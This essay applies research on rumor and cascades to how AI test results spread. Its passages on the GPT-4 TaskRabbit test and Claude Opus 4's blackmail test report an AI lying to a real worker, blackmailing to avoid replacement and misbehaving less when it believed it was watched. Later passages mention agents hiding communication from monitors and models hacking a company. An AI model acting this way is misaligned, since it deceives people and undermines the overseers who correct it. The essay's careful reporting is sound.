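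The story attracted more attention than the testers had expected, and they later published a six-page record, Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*. They had chosen the task of hiring a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and had provided a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250. They had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked for the model and described each page in text. While checking the new account, the model ran into another CAPTCHA and planned to hand it to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve it. The testers explain that they gave such help to explore abilities just beyond those of current models.

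GPT-4 wrote the job description, picked the worker from a list and composed the messages. It also chose to hide the truth and made up the excuse about eyesight. The published record shows no instruction to conceal anything, although the testers did not publish the whole prompt and had given the model a false name to use. The run failed because the puzzle had expired by the time the model went back to submit the answer.

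Early reporters had only OpenAI's summary, which Vice quoted. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, filed the test as an incident that harmed the worker. Although this was an experiment, the worker was a real person, unlike the engineer in the Claude test, and received a false answer. In fall 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on television. In his version, GPT-4 went to a website where it could hire humans and duped one of them. Quanta Magazine's essayist calls this wildly misleading, because the testers had told the model to hire someone there, but adds that Harari's version is nearly identical to OpenAI's.

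The critics have also made mistakes. Futurism reported that someone had prompted the model to hide that it was a robot, but in the record those words are the model's own reasoning. OpenAI had written that the model reasoned this way "when prompted to reason out loud", which probably caused the confusion. Quanta corrected its description of how humans guided the model, but the corrected essay still attributes the instructions to OpenAI's researchers, though the Alignment Research Center ran the test.

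*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a post on a personal blog, gives a closer reading of the test. It points out that the worker opened the account without asking about robots, and that the question came up only after the tester had sent the model back for more help. The blogger thinks a fair researcher would have stopped there. This is partly right, since the model might not have lied in this run without the tester's hint. But the model had chosen to check the login, and the hint was about who could solve the puzzle, not what to tell them.

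Splitting the story into two claims resolves much of the disagreement. The claim that GPT-4 came up with the idea of hiring a human is false, because the testers gave it that task, but it did make up a lie and tell it to a real person. Quanta's essayist explains the lie by saying that chatbots produce plausible text, and that poor eyesight is a likely reason for needing this sort of help. That may well explain why GPT-4 chose this excuse, but the answer was still false.

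### How much people and machines leave out

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman measured this kind of loss in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). In their experiments, people who had not seen a picture passed a description of it from one to the next. About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings. The remaining details became more prominent, and people changed them to fit their expectations. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while talking to a Black man. In more than half of the chains with that picture, someone at some point said the Black man was holding the razor. The participants could not ask each other questions or look at the picture again, so they probably lost more details than people who click through to a source.

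Experts and their press offices also leave conditions out. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. A third of the press releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the paper did, and 36% of those about animal research exaggerated what it meant for humans. When a press release exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. For animal research the figures were 86% and 10%. The study can't show that the press releases caused the exaggeration, since press officers and journalists may each have exaggerated the same findings independently. But it fits the GPT-4 story, where OpenAI's short version came first and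 reporters left out the same conditions. The Claude headlines are more like the 18% of stories that exaggerated when the press release had not, because Anthropic had published the conditions. Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, which suggests that universities gained little by exaggerating.

Many people now read about research in summaries written by language models. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often changed a past-tense result about particular patients into a general claim in the present tense, so that a treatment that "was effective" in a study became one that "is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds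 of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better or worse. The imaginary post about Claude makes the same change of tense, from what a model did in certain runs to what it "does" to people.

Replacing human-sounding verbs such as "scheme" and "lash back" in a retelling may not do much to reduce alarm. Fortune (2025) noted headlines in the first week that Claude Opus 4 "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail". For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people neutral articles about AI, either with human-like wording or with that wording edited out. The wording had little or no effect on opinions about matters such as losing control of AI. Another 97 people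 read articles that warned of severe dangers, and their views shifted substantially. This suggests that a retelling's content matters more than its vocabulary, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in the experiment read about the same test with and without its conditions.

### What a constructed test can show

Fortune (2025) pointed out that the blackmail test was contrived but showed that the model is capable of unethical strategic reasoning when its survival is at stake and it has no ethical option. It would therefore also be a mistake to dismiss the story as nonsense because the company was fictional and the model's options were limited.

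In the later study's control version, which had no threat and no conflicting goal, none of the models attempted blackmail, so an affair in the inbox was not enough to cause it. The researchers never told any model to blackmail anyone. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 86% of runs without an assigned goal, which is hard to reconcile with the Quanta essayist's conclusion that such behavior is nothing to fear unless people ask for it. Adding instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage cut the rate from 96% to 37%.

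The model may have recognized that it was being tested and played along. To check this, the researchers instructed Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Across 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% and attempted blackmail in 55.1% of those runs. It wrote that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% and attempted blackmail in 6.5% of those. Anthropic takes this as a sign that more realistic tests might produce more blackmail, but warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

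The same numbers work out at about 80 blackmail attempts in the 431 runs where the model gave a verdict, or 19%. Even if it had attempted blackmail in all of the other 69 runs, the total would have been 30%, far below the usual 86% or more, so one added notice prevented most of the blackmail. The researchers had also repeatedly adjusted their prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, and had put the important emails close together, which may have nudged the models to use them. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would attempt blackmail at work, and when the study came out Anthropic knew of no case outside a test.

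Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts that models have a survival instinct, told Quanta that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

An accurate retelling of the system card test fits in one sentence: "In a fictional scenario that left it only blackmail or replacement, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs." An article should also mention the instruction about long-term consequences, because Anthropic lists it among the conditions that brought out extreme behavior. A headline could read "Given only blackmail or replacement in a staged test, Claude usually chose blackmail", which is three words longer than Axios's. An accurate version of the older story would be "Testers told GPT-4 to hire a worker and helped it along the way, but it made up its own lie when the worker asked if it was a robot."

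## Recognizing content that people pass on whether or not it is true

People who retell an AI test drop most of its conditions and keep a few details, such as the blackmail or the lie. Content biases help explain which details they keep. Psychologists have studied several of these biases by giving people stories with different kinds of content and seeing what they remember, believe or pass on. The stories were usually about things like flights, running shoes and hospital infections, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

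### Bad news

Bad events tend to hold attention and stay in memory better than good ones. The usual explanation for this negativity bias is that missing a danger did our ancestors more harm, and sooner, than missing an opportunity.

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) passed a story along 92 chains of four people each. In the story, a girl flying to Australia sits near a man with a nasty cold, which is bad, and moves up to business class, which is good. She also sees a man take an old woman's bag, and he could be either helping her or robbing her. The bad events survived retelling better than the good ones, and people increasingly described the ambiguous ones as bad. Participants' anxiety made no difference, although the researchers had expected anxious people to pass on more bad news. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) later reused the story in *Large language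 models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*.

Many AI test results are ambiguous. If a laboratory reports that a model stopped halfway through a task, the model may have run out of time, but after a few retellings people may be saying that it refused an order.

In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the experiment, Piers Kelly pointed out that fiction needs a problem to be interesting, so people might keep fewer bad events if they thought the story was true. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* partly answers this, because its participants read articles about a real chemical, triclosan. In the articles, 36% of the statements were negative, compared with 43% in the messages that unstressed participants then wrote to inform somebody else. But the share of positive statements also grew, from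 9% to 13%, while the share of neutral ones fell, and only 37% of the statements in stressed participants' messages were negative.

The audience also affects what people pass on. In one experiment that Stubbersfield reviews, people favored negative content only when no listener was present. In another, they preferred to send positive stories to strangers and negative ones to friends. It is hard to predict from these results what people will share on social media, where readers are absent but many are strangers.

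### Warnings

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, tested whether people also believe warnings more readily. They wrote two versions of each of ten facts, one stressing a danger and the other a benefit. Someone reporting on an AI test could likewise write that a model lied in 5% of runs or that it didn't lie in 95%. Participants saw only one version of each fact and rated how likely it was to be true, from 1 to 7. In the first study, 202 people rated the danger versions 4.74 on average and the benefit versions 4.34. In the second, 977 people rated them 4.59 and 4.16. The gap was slightly bigger among people who saw the world as dangerous.

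Both versions of a statement were equally true, so the gap of about 0.4 points came from the wording. Fessler and colleagues don't regard this as simply a mistake, because someone who chooses to mention a danger is usually giving a warning, which is also information. Still, readers can check for the effect by reversing how a claim is framed. If they readily believe the 5% version of the AI report but doubt the 95% version, they are reacting to the wording.

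Threats are one kind of bad news. Blaine and Boyer (2018), in *Origins of sinister rumors*, distinguished them from other bad news in descriptions of products such as a running shoe. The sentence saying that the shoe's strap could sprain an ankle was a threat, while the one saying that its fabric might smell was only negative. According to the American Council on Science and Health, each description had two threatening sentences, two negative ones and four neutral ones. Twenty-five people chose seven of the eight sentences to pass on, the next 25 chose six of those seven, and so on for five rounds. Nobody had to retell the sentences from memory.

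Threats lasted longest, even when the researchers called them rare or put their probability at 2%. People wanted more detail about these unlikely threats 63% of the time, compared with 38% for negative statements and 34% for likely benefits. Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* calls the result particularly surprising, since one might expect people to share what is most useful. The result suggests that adding "in rare cases" to a headline about a dangerous AI makes the headline more accurate but may not slow its spread.

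One possible motive for passing on warnings is reputation. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* proposes that people judge someone who passes on a warning to be more competent. Blaine and Boyer doubt that this is the whole explanation. Their own experiments covered only physical dangers, so the results apply more directly to a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine than to an AI that escapes human control.

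### Gossip, disgust and amusement

According to one theory, primates evolved large brains mainly to keep track of one another. If so, people should remember social information better than nonsocial information, such as facts about the weather. Mesoudi and colleagues tested this in 2006 with transmission chains, using social material such as a student's affair with a professor and nonsocial material such as a student oversleeping and missing a lecture. People passed on more of the social material, and did so more accurately. They passed on ordinary interactions between people as well as they passed on gossip. In a later experiment with urban legends, social information had an advantage over information about survival when people retold the legends, but not when they chose which ones to read or pass on.

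The news agency AFP's sentence about Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern. AFP kept the threat and the engineer's affair but left out the instruction to consider long-term consequences, which involves no relationship between people. One sentence is weak evidence, and a journalist might keep the affair because it explains the threat.

Disgust keeps people away from sources of disease, which would explain why disgusting details lasted longer in Eriksson and Coultas's work. But when they and a colleague repeated the work with Americans and Indians, only the Americans favored disgusting legends, while both groups favored amusing ones. Another experiment compared several emotions and found that the strength of the emotion, not its type, predicted how faithfully people retold a story. By contrast, *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* found that negative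 emotion strongly helped details survive and positive emotion did not.

Good deeds may also help a story spread. *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'* (Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues, 2019) found an advantage for morally good content, though not for moral content in general. AI stories are rarely disgusting, so the other feelings probably matter more. A story about a chatbot failing a child's riddle is funny and appeals to people who think AI is overrated. Enthusiasts have their own stories, such as one about a chatbot spotting an illness the doctors missed.

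### Machines that want something

People assume that objects have no wishes, that animals die and that a person can't walk through a wall. Pascal Boyer proposed in 1994 that ideas spread well if they break one or two such assumptions and keep the rest. A ghost, for example, passes through walls but thinks and behaves much like a person. The broken assumption makes the idea stand out, and the intact ones keep it easy to understand. Psychologists call such ideas minimally counterintuitive. In one experiment, people remembered lists best when only a minority of the items were counterintuitive. Other researchers found that the effect depends on whether the odd element helps make the story coherent.

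A story about a computer program that fears deletion fits the pattern, because the program breaks an assumption about objects while the setting, an office full of emails, is ordinary. But the experiments used folktales and invented creatures, not chatbots. People who talk to a chatbot every day may no longer think of it as an object, and if so, a chatbot with wishes would not break that assumption.

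People who fake a story can put anything they like in it, so fakes show what their makers expect to spread. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) described a series of viral, AI-generated videos in which a humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown runs through a city with police behind it. According to a caption on X, robots follow commands, but this one "turned and ran on its own". On TikTok, the robot overturned a popcorn cart, scored a soccer goal and fell into a flower seller's cart. On YouTube, it glanced back at the police and seemed worried. The videos combine a disobedient machine with mild danger and slapstick. Some of the posts had tags such as #AIVideo, so people may have shared them as jokes without believing them. Lead Stories gives no view counts, so it is unclear how widely the videos spread.

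### Retelling a story and sharing it online

Most transmission chain experiments imitate storytelling, but people can share a post without remembering or even understanding it. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) tested the same three stories with both retelling and sharing. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail. In a story about a hospital outbreak, for example, the disease came from feces in the toilets in the disgusting version and spread by touch in the neutral one. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold the stories in chains of three. In the second, 1,200 people said whether they would share them, half anonymously on a large site like Reddit and half with friends.

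| Added content | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | More survived | Shared more | Shared more |
| Threatening | More survived | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Shared less | No clear difference |

Only negative content had an advantage in both experiments; threat-related content had one only in retelling. In anonymous sharing, the odds of sharing the negative version were about 1.9 times the odds of sharing the neutral one (coefficient 0.644, e^0.644 ≈ 1.9).

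The retelling results depend on which details one counts. Acerbi counted every detail of the story that survived, on the assumption that one gripping detail makes the whole story more memorable. When Acerbi counted only the detail that differed between versions, negative content still had an advantage, but threat lost its advantage and disgust gained one. The study also used only one story of each kind, and the two versions of the negative story differed more strongly than those of the other stories, which may be why negative content had an advantage.

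Acerbi's result for threats seems to contradict Blaine and Boyer's, since neither sharing task required people to retell anything. The results may differ because people faced different choices. Blaine and Boyer's participants had to pass on most of the sentences and could only decide which to drop. Acerbi's could decline to share anything, and they agreed to share only 27% of the time anonymously and 18% of the time with friends. A person writing a post about an AI study has to choose among details, as in Blaine and Boyer's task, while a person deciding whether to repost it can decline, as in Acerbi's. Threats might therefore affect what posts contain more than which posts people forward.

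### Retelling by language models

Language models also retell stories with biases of their own. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested the January 2023 version of ChatGPT on material from five experiments with people, including the flight to Australia and the running shoe. They asked it to summarize a text, then summarize its summary, then summarize that one. They ran each chain five times.

ChatGPT favored the same content that people had. It kept a larger share of negative details than positive ones, by about 12 percentage points. The advantage was 32 points for social details and 52 for threats. It also favored gender stereotypes and, in a text modeled on creation myths, oddities such as chin hairs that turn into spiders. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single summary is enough to bias a story. ChatGPT did not evolve these biases as humans may have, so the researchers think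 it picked them up from the human writing in its training data. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* takes this as a sign that the biases also operate outside the laboratory.

Results from other tests of language models are more mixed. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports that the emotional tone stayed stable. Its 1,068 raters judged whole retellings, including anything the reteller had invented, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted only the original details. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) mentions work in which models, unlike people, favored factual information. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that models from three families changed the sentiment of a text in about 22% of cases.

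In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. They passed texts along chains of 100 AI agents, telling each agent to share the important parts with the next, and ran 100 chains for each condition. Emotional language became milder, especially where it expressed moral outrage or similar feelings. Texts that had differed in certainty all ended up sounding moderately confident, and hedges, quotations and attributions tended to disappear. Gemini made stories calmer, whereas ChatGPT had kept the threats in the earlier study. The two studies used different texts and instructions, so we can't conclude from them that newer models have lost the older bias.

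### A coding sheet for AI claims

The experiments suggest five questions to ask about any claim.

| Feature | Question | Example that counts | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Does something go badly? | A chatbot refunds the wrong customer | A chatbot learns Danish |
| Threat | Could it injure people or take away their control of something important? | A chatbot recommends a deadly dose | A chatbot refunds the wrong customer |
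| Social | Do people, or machines in the role of people, do something to one another? | A chatbot lies to a customer | A chatbot miscounts the stock |
| Strong emotion | Would the wording make most readers afraid, angry, disgusted, awed or amused? | A chatbot swears at a bishop | A chatbot is slow on Mondays |
| Machine with a mind | Does a machine want, fear, plan or invent something? | A chatbot begs to stay switched on | A chatbot goes offline |

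Coders should judge the exact words that circulated, and judge a headline separately from its article. They should do this before checking whether the claim is true, and write "unclear" when they can't decide.

The first three rows of the table below apply the sheet to the story of Facebook's bargaining bots. The first two are 2017 headlines that Kahn quotes, the first from the Telegraph, and the third is a plain statement of what happened. The fourth row comes from a tech site's 2026 headline about Moltbook, and the last is a dull finding from Ghafouri and Ferrara.

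| Wording | Negative | Threat | Social | Strong emotion | Machine with a mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language" | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| "Facebook AI creates its own language in creepy preview of our potential future" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook's chatbots drifted into shorthand because training did not reward ordinary English | No | No | No | No | No |
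| An AI is "calling on other AIs to invent a secret language to avoid humans" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| AI agents that relayed a news story 100 times kept about 9 of its 26 details | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The plain statement has none of the five features. The headlines got theirs from the shutdown, the word "creepy" and verbs that make the shorthand sound deliberate. By 2026 retellers had also given the machines a motive, which was to avoid humans. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind the 2017 bots, told Kahn that people keep reading intentions into things that have reasonable mechanical explanations. As with the man with the bag, retellers took something ambiguous, in this case gibberish, and settled on the sinister reading.

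The frightening reading may still be right in some cases. Kahn adds that future agents might well develop private ways of communicating that people struggle to monitor, if developers train them mainly by rewarding success at shared tasks. In research from about the same time as Facebook's, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel at OpenAI had already seen agents invent a language to coordinate. Their finding was about as important as Facebook's, but it had no shutdown story attached.

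The relay finding is arguably at least as important as the 2017 one. Both concern what happens when AI systems talk to one another, but the relays are closer to how people already use AI, as when one model summarizes a report and another rewrites the summary. After 100 relays, human readers found texts more credible and remembered fewer of the facts. The same finding would score higher under the headline "AI agents are secretly deleting doubt from your news". The sheet applies to wording because the wording determines whether a finding is dull or catchy.

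### How coding misleads

Almost any story has at least one of the five features. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017), in *Cognitive Evolution and the Transmission of Popular Narratives*, coded 254 urban legends from a random sample on Snopes, a fact-checking site. About 92% had at least one of the features. Emotional content appeared in 78%, social information in 77%, survival information in 27%, stereotypes in 23% and minimally counterintuitive ideas in 6%. Amusement (47%) was much more common than fear (14%), disgust (13%) or anger (4%).

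Stubbersfield and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the biases helped make the legends popular. But they coded no unpopular stories, and a school newsletter might score nearly as high, since most of its items involve people. Similarly, if 18 of 20 widely shared AI claims contain a threat, but so do 17 of 20 claims that hardly anyone shared, the first figure is weak evidence that threats help claims spread. The comparison claims should come from the same weeks and the same kinds of source, because otherwise the two groups may differ for reasons unrelated to content.

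Definitions can also change the result. Fessler and colleagues had seven students code 220 popular urban legends, and the students identified a hazard in 78% of their ratings and a benefit in 24%. Stubbersfield and colleagues' figure for survival information was only 27%. Fessler and colleagues counted anything that imposes harm or other costs, while Stubbersfield and colleagues counted only actual or possible injury and death. The samples differed too, but someone who wants to show that AI news is full of threats could strengthen their case just by choosing the broader definition.

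A second coder helps, provided that the coders work separately and don't know which claims spread or what the researcher hopes to find. Their raw agreement can be deceptive, however. If a feature appears in 6% of stories, two coders who each say "yes" at random 6% of the time will agree on about 89% of them (0.06² + 0.94²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

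Coders who labeled at random would get a kappa of about 0. In Acerbi's retelling experiment, two coders agreed 94% of the time with a kappa of 0.88, which implies that chance would have produced about 50% agreement. Stubbersfield and colleagues report 88% agreement on a sample of 50 legends but no kappa, so their figure could be good or poor depending on how common each feature was.

They also left out every story that Snopes had rated true. To learn whether a feature helps false AI claims spread more than true ones, a researcher would need to compare claims that are true and widely shared, true and ignored, false and widely shared, and false and ignored.

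## Recognizing the effect of who shares a claim and how many already have

How far a claim spreads depends on who shares it as well as how it is worded. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, got just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI's message was presumably much the same in both places, but the creator already had an audience.

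The same article describes a case where a new title preceded a rise in views on the same channel. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, posted one about Anthropic's blackmail experiments, and it flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. A content bias is the more likely explanation here, though YouTube may also have started recommending the video for other reasons.

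### Telling the causes apart

The two main context biases are prestige bias, a tendency to adopt ideas because of who holds them, and conformist bias, a tendency to adopt ideas because many people hold them. For example, MIT's prestige helped spread the figure that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. Two other causes of a claim's spread are easy to mistake for these biases. A ranking algorithm, the program that decides which posts a site shows to whom, can multiply a post's audience without making anyone more inclined to believe it. People may also share a claim because they gain from its spread.

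| Possible cause | What to compare | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Different claims from one account | The frightening or funny ones spread further |
| Prestige bias | One claim from famous and unknown accounts | The famous account's viewers repost it at a higher rate |
| Conformist bias | One post early and late in its spread | Viewers repost it at a higher rate once its count is high |
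| Ranking algorithm | Views and reposts of one post | Views jump while the repost rate stays level or falls |
| Self-interest | People who would gain and equally informed people who wouldn't | Mostly the people who would gain share it |

The repost rate matters because fame brings an audience as well as respect. Suppose a famous researcher's post reaches a million people and 2,000 repost it, while a student's post of the same claim reaches 1,000 people and 2 repost it. The rate is 0.2% for both, so the researcher's standing brought more viewers but didn't make them more willing to repost it. Real comparisons are messier, since the two audiences probably differ in other ways.

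Algorithms also differ between sites. Acerbi reports that on TikTok a post's early engagement strongly predicts how far it will travel, while the size of the account matters little. Facebook and LinkedIn mostly show people posts from those they already know. A claim that spreads widely only on TikTok may therefore have spread more because of TikTok's ranking than because of the prestige of anyone who shared it. Engagement counts can also be fake. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, explains in *Transparency is Censorship* that people use bot networks to make something look widely supported.

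### How sensible people can copy a mistake

An information cascade begins when people reasonably ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. For example, a group of programmers might want to know whether a new AI model writes better code than the old one. Before anyone tries it, both answers are equally likely. Each programmer tests the model for an afternoon and has a 70% chance of getting the right impression. They announce their verdicts one after another, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

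The first programmer announces what their own test suggested. The second does the same, because even if the first verdict disagrees with the second test, the evidence is balanced and gives no reason to switch. The two verdicts can then both be positive, both be negative, or differ.

| First two impressions | Probability | What the third programmer does |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Agrees with them |
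| Both wrong | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Agrees with them |
| One right, one wrong | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | Relies on their own test |

If the first two programmers agree, the third should agree with them even when the third's own test points the other way. That test cancels only one of the two earlier verdicts, and the other still leaves a 70% chance that the first two are right. The fourth programmer knows the third would have agreed in any case, so learns nothing from the third verdict. Everyone afterward is in the same position and copies the first two.

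The first two agree 58% of the time and are both wrong 9% of the time, so about 15.5% of these cascades (0.09 / 0.58) are wrong. If the first two disagree, their impressions cancel out and the third and fourth programmers start again with the same odds.

A thousand people in such a cascade are no more reliable than the first two, who are right about 84.5% of the time. If 101 programmers had instead recorded their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in 10,000. When many people endorse a claim about AI, it therefore helps to ask how many of them looked into it before they knew what the others thought.

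One good test can outweigh a whole crowd if the crowd's belief rests on only two agreeing impressions. If each impression is right 70% of the time, together they give odds of (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in the crowd's favor. A test that is right 90% of the time and gets the opposite answer gives odds of 9 to 1 against the crowd. The crowd is then about 62% likely to be wrong, regardless of its size.

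In the example, everyone knows the order of the verdicts and how reliable each test is. Online, people rarely know either, and they usually don't see those who looked into a claim and decided not to share it. Someone who puts more weight on their own test than the calculation does will be wrong more often, but their verdict will give everyone else new information.

### Cascades that feed on repetition

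*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how two kinds of cascade combine with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people repeat a claim about a danger, others can recall it more easily, so they find it more plausible and repeat it themselves.

Some people who repeat a claim about AI are in an informational cascade, where they believe the claim because others seem to. Others are in a reputational cascade, where they speak as if they agree in order to win approval or avoid criticism. An anonymous survey can help tell the two apart, because people who were only protecting their reputations should answer differently in private. Either kind of cascade can stay within one group. People worried about AI might come to treat a prediction as settled while another group comes to see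 it as ridiculous, without either group learning anything new.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who try to start such cascades. These people may work for companies, governments, charities or the media, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. Some publicize huge damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups publicize disasters to build support for regulation.

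An availability cascade can start from a true claim. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include both McCarthyism and the struggle for Black civil rights, and they write that such campaigns often help society by forcing debate on neglected problems. Joining a cascade can also be reasonable, since a person who knows little about a risk often does well to rely on others.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applies Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades to AI and says that a cascade can amplify a true warning "exactly as readily" as a false one. This claim goes further than the original theory, which allows for counter-mechanisms that sometimes keep beliefs in line with the facts. Those mechanisms should slow false claims more than true ones.

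### Three resignations with similar warnings

Lichtenberg tried to explain why one researcher's warning spread so much further than earlier ones. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Earlier warnings had come from Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and from Mrinank Sharma when he left Anthropic in February 2026.

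| | Leike | Sharma | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 6.1 million | About 1 million | Over 100 million |
| Job | Co-led a team on controlling advanced AI | Led a team researching safeguards | Helped train models |
| Main warning | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" |
| Public opposition to data centers | Barely existed | Becoming a majority | Large majority |

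The view counts were taken at different times after each post appeared. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Research Lead Resigns With Public Warning* reports that Sharma's post had reached about a million views on its first afternoon. Lichtenberg gives the same number for the first 48 hours, and neither figure is a final total. Coxon's post had over 115 million views a day after it appeared, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million a day later, according to Forlini (2026). The gap is far too large for timing to explain, but the exact ratio is not reliable. View counts can also overstate how many people saw a post, since one person can view it several times, although PBS reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people.

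The authors' prestige can't explain the gap. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and was the least senior of the three. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous researchers in the field, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about similar dangers, but that didn't cause a comparable reaction.

The prestige of the people who agreed with Coxon is a more likely explanation for the post's reach. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account. In *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer argues that these endorsements made the post spread, because colleagues had stayed silent after earlier resignations.

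The order of events partly supports this. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported Hubinger's reply within hours of the post, early enough for the reply to have helped it spread. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't publicly agree with Coxon until September 13. The post had 169 million views by that morning, most of them by September 10, so his agreement can't have caused them. The post's popularity could also have led to some of the endorsements, because people are more likely to comment on a post that many others are discussing.

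Public mood had also changed. By September 2026, 64% of Americans in one poll said building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and Lichtenberg thinks this hostility gave Coxon a receptive audience. That seems plausible, but 77% were worried about electricity prices, which have little to do with extinction. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, points instead to events closer to what Coxon was warning about, such as OpenAI's models hacking the AI company Hugging Face. Lambert also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized the company's safety practices, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day.

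The messages were less alike than they seem. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the line he quotes from it is about a company's priorities, not about anyone dying. Sharma's letter attributed the world's peril to a "whole series of interconnected crises", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, and commentators had to guess at a safety motive. The letter also had four footnotes and a poem, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. Coxon named two companies, a danger and a date. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his prediction of systems that can "hack anything". A content bias toward threats could explain some of the difference.

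Coxon's post got about 1 repost for every 1,000 views (164,000 from 169 million), while Sharma's got about 5 (5,000 from a million). Since viewers were less likely to repost Coxon's post, its reach probably depended heavily on news coverage, X's ranking algorithm and people who quoted it. However, a post that spreads far beyond its author's followers usually reaches less interested people, which would lower the rate anyway.

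The three posts differ in too many ways to show how much each cause contributed. A better comparison would use several warnings from the same week, some endorsed by colleagues and some not.

The endorsements are also evidence, but their strength depends on the claim. Coxon said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Hubinger is one of those people, so his reply is direct evidence that some of them do. It is much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone, because Hubinger called the 10% a personal estimate, and colleagues who work together and read the same things don't form their opinions independently. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and thinks lab culture distorts employees' forecasts. Still, lab employees' opinions deserve some weight because they see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders don't.

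### What a simulation of retweets could separate

With millions of posts instead of three, researchers can try to estimate the causes statistically. Youngblood, Stubbersfield and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theory tweets*, studied nearly 4 million tweets from people who promoted false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 US election. They built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many artificial users each follow simple rules. The 341,676 simulated users had the follower counts and activity levels of real ones. Every six simulated hours, some of them either wrote a new tweet or retweeted an old one, with this probability:

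chance of retweeting a tweet ∝ F^a × T^d × M^c / age^g

F is the number of retweets the tweet already has, T is its author's follower count, and M is how attractive its content is. The exponents determine how much each factor matters. If d is 0, follower count has no effect, and if d is 1, doubling T doubles the chance of a retweet. The researchers ran the simulation 500,000 times with different exponents to find which best reproduced the real pattern, in which a few tweets got many retweets and most got hardly any.

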